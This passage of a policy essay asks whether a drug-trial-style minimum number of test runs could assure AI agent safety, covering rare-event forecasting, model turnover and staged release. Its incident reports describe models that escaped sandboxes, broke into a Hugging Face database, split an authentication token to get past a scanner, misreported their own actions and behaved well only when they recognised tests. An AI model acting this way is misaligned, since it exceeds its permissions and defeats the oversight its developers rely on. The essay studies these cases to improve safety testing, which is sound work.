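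The figure also cannot be read as a rate in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Each of these conditions could have raised the rate, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. A company's customers would also set their agents many different tasks, while all 122 runs posed essentially the same challenge. Running 1,500 would have narrowed the interval without making the result more representative.

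The count also depended on how closely people looked. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic from one of its testing systems, and staff then found the full set of affected runs by reviewing the records with automated scans and expert analysis. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Without such a review, a laboratory's report of "no incidents in 122 runs" would be much weaker evidence.

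### Setting the size of a test against the scale of use

OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If a harm affected one in a million of them each week, that would be 1,200 people a week. By early 2012, 212 of nearly 100,000 natalizumab patients had developed the brain infection PML. The hypothetical chatbot harm is about 2,000 times rarer per person, but it would produce more than five times as many cases in a single week.

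A test of 1,500 people who used the chatbot for a week would have about a 1 in 670 chance of including one such case. If it found none, the upper limit on the rate would be 1 in 500, which at OpenAI's scale would still allow 2.4 million people to be harmed each week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need three million user-weeks without a case, and someone would have to check what happened in all of them.

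How much this matters depends on how severe the harm is. A developer could reasonably accept 1,200 rude answers a week, but not 1,200 sets of usable instructions for making a poison.

### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

A drug trial shows only whether each patient had the event. With a language model, a tester can also estimate how likely a prompt is to cause a failure, by running the prompt many times or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none occurred. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

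They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. It varies enormously, and most of the danger often lies in the few queries with the highest values. A larger deployment is more likely to include a really dangerous query, so the team forecasts how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. The procedure has four steps:

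1. Take a sample of queries, for example 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

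The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top scores follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel. If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, every tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by the same fraction. For example, if the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Under this assumption, it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

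| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

In this example, a developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast implies that a deployment of a million queries would probably include one that goes wrong about once in every 15 attempts.

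The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer during deployment. It uses the formula for detection probability, with a separate p for each query. The chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

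For the main test, another AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to obtain instructions for making that substance. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

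The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to predict 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin. A developer who expected a harm to reach 1,200 people a week would have to plan for anything from 120 to 12,000, and more than a quarter of the forecasts were off by more than that.

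In a more realistic experiment, the team ran 10,000 queries at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the answers contained a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The team also asked a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of background instructions, to see whether any would lead it to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

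The biggest gap is between the scale of the experiments and the scale of real use. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but they note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude. They expect this to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but nobody has checked whether the trend holds that far, and their forecasts of the worst query drifted upwards as the range increased.

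The result also depends on ten queries, so a different sample could give a noticeably different line, and the published forecasts have no error bars. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment, which is the condition Ladkin and Littlewood set for software. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers will violate this assumption.

#### Later methods

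OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those it will receive in use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. The paper presents an alternative, RARETRAP, which elicits an extreme behaviour and then estimates how likely it is under a reference set of prompts. It applies RARETRAP to runaway use of computing resources in 12 models, including two frontier models. The estimate applies only to the reference prompts and would change if real users asked for different things.

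*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where it is not feasible to run the model and count failures. One technique it covers breaks a rare event into stages. If 1 prompt in 100 reaches the first warning level, 1 in 100 of those reaches the next, and so on through four levels, the probability of the final event is 1 in 100 million. A tester who can generate enough prompts at each level might need only thousands of runs. However, an error at any stage carries through to the final figure, and the tester needs a score that rises as the model approaches the harmful behaviour.

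Another technique, importance sampling, draws answers from a source that produces harmful ones far more often, then gives each harmful answer less weight to correct for this. If a deliberately unsafe copy of a model gives a harmful answer in one run out of ten, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give those same answers, the estimate for the original is 1 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to reduce the computation their own forecasts require. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also aims to estimate the probability of harmful outputs efficiently, and proposes that developers use such estimates when deciding whether to release a model.

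These estimates are difficult to check. Suppose the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 100,000 and a method puts it at 1 in a billion. The difference is only 0.00001, so the estimate would look nearly perfect by an ordinary measure of error. Over a billion prompts, though, the developer would expect one harmful answer and get about 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore introduces a family of scoring rules for very small probabilities, which researchers can adjust to penalise errors in one direction more heavily. Applying these rules still requires knowing the true probability, so in practice researchers have to test the method on events common enough to count and then rely on it for rarer ones.

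## Judging whether a fixed exposure norm would work for AI

A minimum number of test runs could reveal an AI agent's common failures before release, but the same number of patients gives stronger assurance about a drug. E1's numbers support a conclusion only if the product stays the same, the people in the trials resemble later users, and most harms appear early. One person's outcome also must not affect another's, and being in a trial must not change how anyone reacts. Drugs meet these conditions imperfectly, and AI systems violate several of them outright, though AI developers have some advantages that drug companies lack.

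### Models that last less than six months

A tablet sold ten years after approval normally contains the same compound as the tablets in the trials. AI models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Sada El-Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that the company planned to remove the model from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 14 October. A study that enrolled ChatGPT users on the day of release would therefore have lost the model after 174 days, nine days before a six-month cohort finished and more than six months before a one-year cohort did.

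OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.5 in its API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. A researcher could therefore still follow some use of the model for a year, but the results would arrive long after ChatGPT's users had moved to another model.

GPT-5.5 is not unusual. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists three versions of GPT-5.1 that left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI gave paying subscribers only three more months with GPT-5.3 when it introduced GPT-5.5 Instant, a lighter version of GPT-5.5.

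A model can also change while keeping its name. Soon after releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI updated it to write more naturally and use fewer long bulleted lists, as The Decoder (2026) reported. After even a seemingly harmless update like this, a test report on the earlier version no longer describes exactly what people are using. OpenAI also warns users that older chats now run on equivalents from the GPT-5.5 family, so the answers may differ when they continue them. A study that followed ChatGPT users for a year would cover several models in succession.

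Results from an old model are an unreliable guide to a new one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra.

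If OpenAI had counted GPT-6 Astra's test runs towards a quota for GPT-6.1, it would have relied on evidence from a model that behaved better. Testing GPT-6.1 itself revealed the problem, which supports testing before release.

An analyst could give the old runs less weight instead of ignoring them. Suppose the previous model had 10,000 runs without a failure and the new one has 1,500. If each old run counts as a tenth of a new one, the total is 2,500 runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 0.2% to 0.12%. But nobody knows the right weight, and for GPT-6.1 Astra it would have been close to zero. A quota for AI would therefore have to be small enough for a developer to repeat with every version.

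### Testers and users

The gap between testers and users can be wider for AI than for drugs, because one chatbot has so many uses. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it learned more about how people used GPT-4o day to day after it withdrew the model and then restored it. Some paying subscribers depended on it for creative work. Others called it a best friend or a mirror of themselves, according to Quartz. A paid tester who spends an afternoon on a list of tasks is unlikely to form that kind of attachment.

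Suppose 2% of real conversations are of a kind the testers never try, and 1 in 20 of these goes wrong. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. A developer that drew 1,500 conversations at random from real use would have a 78% chance of finding at least one failure, but a developer that used only the testers' list would never find one, however many conversations it ran.

AI developers have an advantage over drug companies, which can't sample next year's patients, because they can draw test tasks from the requests people sent to their previous model. This works less well for new capabilities. If the previous model could work alone for only an hour, its records contain no realistic examples of three-day tasks. The records also won't include attacks that people will invent for the new model.

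### When one run affects another

The formulas treat each run as separate evidence, but an agent's actions can have effects well outside its own test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that the company tested on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model found a gap in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted its results on GitHub.

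OpenAI soon closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. Opus found the submission, used its method and credited it. OpenAI's containment failure had therefore changed the result of Prime Intellect's test, and Prime Intellect might not have known this if Opus hadn't credited the submission.

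Failures can become even less independent after release. One patient's allergic reaction does not make another's more likely, but a user who finds wording that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can publish it, and thousands of people can copy it the same day. The failure rate from the original tests then no longer applies.

E1 also assumes that only the person taking the drug is at risk, but AI agents can harm people outside the test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from OpenAI's isolated environment during a cyber security test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a test flight crashing onto people who weren't passengers.

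A quota could cause harm by requiring more runs of a dangerous model. If 1 run in 1,000 affects outsiders, 3,000 runs would affect them about three times on average. Better containment reduces the danger but also makes the test less realistic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that companies should train their most advanced models without live internet access. An agent that never had this access in training or testing may behave differently when a customer provides it.

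### When the model recognises the test

A patient's liver reacts to a drug in the same way inside and outside a trial, but a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Its behaviour depends on the text it receives, which may contain signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves well only when it detects such signs, a test that finds no problems is falsely reassuring.

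In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting "specific blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The effect on a quota can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its n test runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs are informative, so if none of them goes wrong, the upper limit becomes:

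3 / [n × (1 − r)]

For 1,500 clean runs, the limit is 0.2% if the model recognises none of them as tests, 0.4% if it recognises half, and 2% if it recognises nine-tenths. If it recognises them all, the runs provide no information about ordinary use. The formula also gives too low a limit if the most dangerous situations are the easiest to recognise, because failures were most likely in those situations.

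Being tested can also make behaviour worse. The data at Hugging Face included the answers to the cyber security test, so the test gave the agents an incentive to break in, which ordinary work would not have done. In another case, OpenAI found a model trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the computers that ran the evaluation. A failure rate measured in tests may therefore be too low or too high, and running more of the same tests will not correct it.

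Developers can reduce the problem by including work that employees do with the model for their own jobs, which has fewer signs of being a test. They still have to detect failures, partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and that reasoning may leave out what matters. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. A developer's estimate of r could therefore be least reliable for its most advanced model.

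### Failures that take time to appear

E1's longer-exposure cohorts are small because ICH believed that most adverse drug events begin early. That premise is reasonable when the risk is a chatbot giving someone dangerous instructions, because this takes only one answer, but it is much weaker for agents.

The model in the NanoGPT contest took an hour to find the gap in its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up on submitting to GitHub. A 30-minute test would have ended before the model found the gap. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so they could become more likely to break an instruction as a run goes on.

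Some failures occur only after a model meets an obstacle. The model that was trying to recover private solutions needed an authentication token, which works like a password. A scanner detected the token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model stated openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

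OpenAI suspended use of the model, created new tests from these failures and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

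These incidents show that late failures happen, but not how common they are, because OpenAI does not say how many sessions took place before or after the changes.

OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is a good argument against using the same tasks every time, but a weaker one against requiring a minimum number of runs, because a developer can change the tasks for each model and still meet the minimum.

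### The case for a quota

AI developers' clearest advantage over drug companies is speed. A phase 3 trial takes years, but a developer that runs 100 copies of an agent at once can complete 1,500 half-hour runs in seven and a half hours. The developer can also run the previous model on the same tasks as a concurrent control, which drug companies often can't maintain in long trials.

A quota is also easy to audit. Outsiders can count runs in a log much more quickly than they can judge whether a long safety argument is sound. The count is only as reliable as the log, but OpenAI's September guidelines already recommend storing agents' records so that nobody can alter them.

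A published minimum would be hard to negotiate down. A company with a launch date and a strong competitor has an incentive to decide it has tested enough. OpenAI has complained about this pressure. According to InfoCom, it says it paused work on its most capable models, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company has also called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". A minimum number of runs could be one of those baselines.

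E1's separate figures for total patients and for patients treated longer also suit AI agents well. Many short runs on different tasks reveal failures that depend on the task, and a smaller number of long runs can reveal failures that take hours to appear.

The main weakness is that the developer usually chooses the tasks. It could fill the quota with easy ones, or train the model on tasks very similar to those in the test. Drug companies can recruit unusually healthy patients, but they can't train patients not to have side effects. Someone independent would therefore have to choose the tasks or at least check them, and checking the tasks is much harder than checking how many there were.

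### Approval, safety cases and outside assessors

Some people want governments to require approval of advanced AI systems before release, as they do for drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and cites a paper by Carpenter and Ezell titled "An FDA for AI". It also points out that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. That precedent is limited, because a device that reads one type of scan has a much narrower use than a general chatbot.

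*Certified Safe* supports approval regulation but acknowledges that an agency would find it hard to protect national security while preserving individual rights. It lists four recommendations that governments should seriously pursue before applying such regulation to frontier models. An agency would also have to decide which changes to a model create a new product, a question that seldom arises with a drug but could arise every few weeks with a chatbot.

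Florida's attorney general has sought something similar in court. According to thezvi, he asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its safeguards.

The main alternative is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case can include test results as well as evidence that more test runs would not provide, such as how the developer trained the model and what would contain it if it misbehaved.

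In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they recommend that several senior managers, each with veto power, review the case before training begins. In November, OpenAI described a broader process, with one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it goes to outside customers.

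thezvi considers the September guidelines far better than current practice, if OpenAI fully implements them, but doubts that they would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. They also leave the final decision with the company that wants to train the model.

Outside assessors could make such arguments more credible. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

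Counts of runs would help answer the questions about tests and internal use, but would help little with the question about training, which requires access to training data. Four months is also long compared with the 174 days that GPT-5.5 was due to spend in ChatGPT. thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give assessors the same access as employees.

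OpenAI's leaders went further around the start of December, proposing that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. According to InfoCom, the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this or what role governments would have. It would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A quota based on test runs would also be hard to compare, because two companies could define a run very differently.

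A quota could be part of a safety case. Developers would have to do a minimum amount of testing, so that a persuasive argument could not make up for a lack of data. They would also have to explain why the minimum was enough for their model or how far they had gone beyond it.

### A hypothetical norm

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate a norm for an agent that does office work and may operate alone for up to 24 hours.

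| Part | Illustrative requirement | Closest equivalent in E1 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad total | 3,000 runs, each on a different task drawn from expected use | About 1,500 people |
| Long-run group | 300 of those runs last 24 hours | 300 to 600 people for six months, 100 for a year |
| Conditions | The model, tools, permissions and safeguards that customers will get | Dose levels intended for clinical use |
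| Comparison | The previous model attempts the same 3,000 tasks | None required, though ICH notes that cause is harder to judge without a control |
| Exceptions | More runs after a serious warning, fewer for a small and closely monitored release | Larger or smaller databases in listed circumstances |
| After release | Expansion in stages, with published counts of runs and failures | No general requirement |

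The broad total is twice E1's because runs are cheap. Doubling the total raises the chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 failure from 78% to 95%. The long runs last 24 hours because that is the longest the developer lets the agent work. If customers could leave the agent working for a week, the long runs would have to last a week too.

The developer would count a failure whenever the agent tried to act outside the scope the user had authorised, even if a safeguard stopped it. thezvi argues for counting attempts this way. Otherwise a model that often tried to escape and always failed would have a perfect record until it met a weaker safeguard.

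Some long runs will end early because the agent finishes or gives up. If a third do, the developer has to start 450 runs for 300 to reach 24 hours. The developer must count the failures in all 450, for the same reason that a drug company must count harms among patients who drop out.

With 100 copies running at once, the new model would complete its runs in four or five days. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check a short run and two hours to check a long one, checking them all would take about 1,300 hours, or more than three weeks for a team of ten. The previous model's runs would add a similar amount of work. Automated checks would be faster, but any failures they missed would make the result look better than it was.

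The comparison would show whether the new model was worse than the old one. If the old model failed in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%, a comparison of 3,000 runs each would have about an 89% chance of finding a significant difference. The developer would repeat the whole programme after retraining the model, but might do only 300 runs after a smaller change, such as adding a new tool. Those 300 runs would detect a serious deterioration but not a subtle one.

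The exceptions would matter most for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cyber security in the company's own safety framework. A single failure of such a model could be severe enough to make a 1-in-1,000 limit far too high. The developer would need stronger containment and methods for estimating much rarer events, or it would have to hold the model back. By contrast, a company might reasonably let 50 employees try an agent after fewer runs if someone monitored their use and could stop the agent.

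#### Expanding the release in stages

By the rule of three, if the next stage of release has k times as many runs as the developer has already completed without a failure, the expected number of failures in that stage is below 3k. This upper bound depends only on the size of the stage relative to the runs already completed, however many those are.

| Size of the next stage | Upper limit on expected failures in that stage | Clean stages needed to go from 3,000 runs to 3 million |
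|---|---|---|
| Equal to all the clean runs so far | 3 | 10 |
| Three times as large | 9 | 5 |
| Ten times as large | 30 | 3 |

A developer might accept 30 badly formatted reports in one stage, but not 30 attempts to break into another company's computers. The calculation requires a person or a reliable monitor to check every run at every stage. It also assumes that new users resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful if the first customers are all software engineers.

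Stages are useful only if the developer can stop between them. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it within minutes, much faster than a drug company can recall tablets from pharmacies. This isn't possible once the model's weights, the numbers that define it, are on other people's computers, so a model released that way would have to meet the full requirement before release.

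#### What a clean result would mean

If none of the 3,000 runs produced a failure, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs on similar tasks would fail under the same conditions. For 24-hour runs, it could claim only that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail. If customers started a million runs a day, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day.

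The result would not apply to the next version of the model, to attackers who adapt to its safeguards, or to harms that build up in users over months. If the model had recognised four-fifths of the runs as tests and behaved well in those, only the other 600 would have been informative, and the limit would be 1 in 200.

A clean result would be even weaker evidence if the developer had tried several times to get it. An agent that fails in 1 run in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the developer makes trivial changes after each unsuccessful attempt and starts again, it has a 40% chance of getting a clean result within ten attempts. A drug company could rarely afford to repeat its trials ten times, but an AI developer could do so within a couple of months. The norm would therefore have to require developers to register every attempt in advance and publish every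 result.
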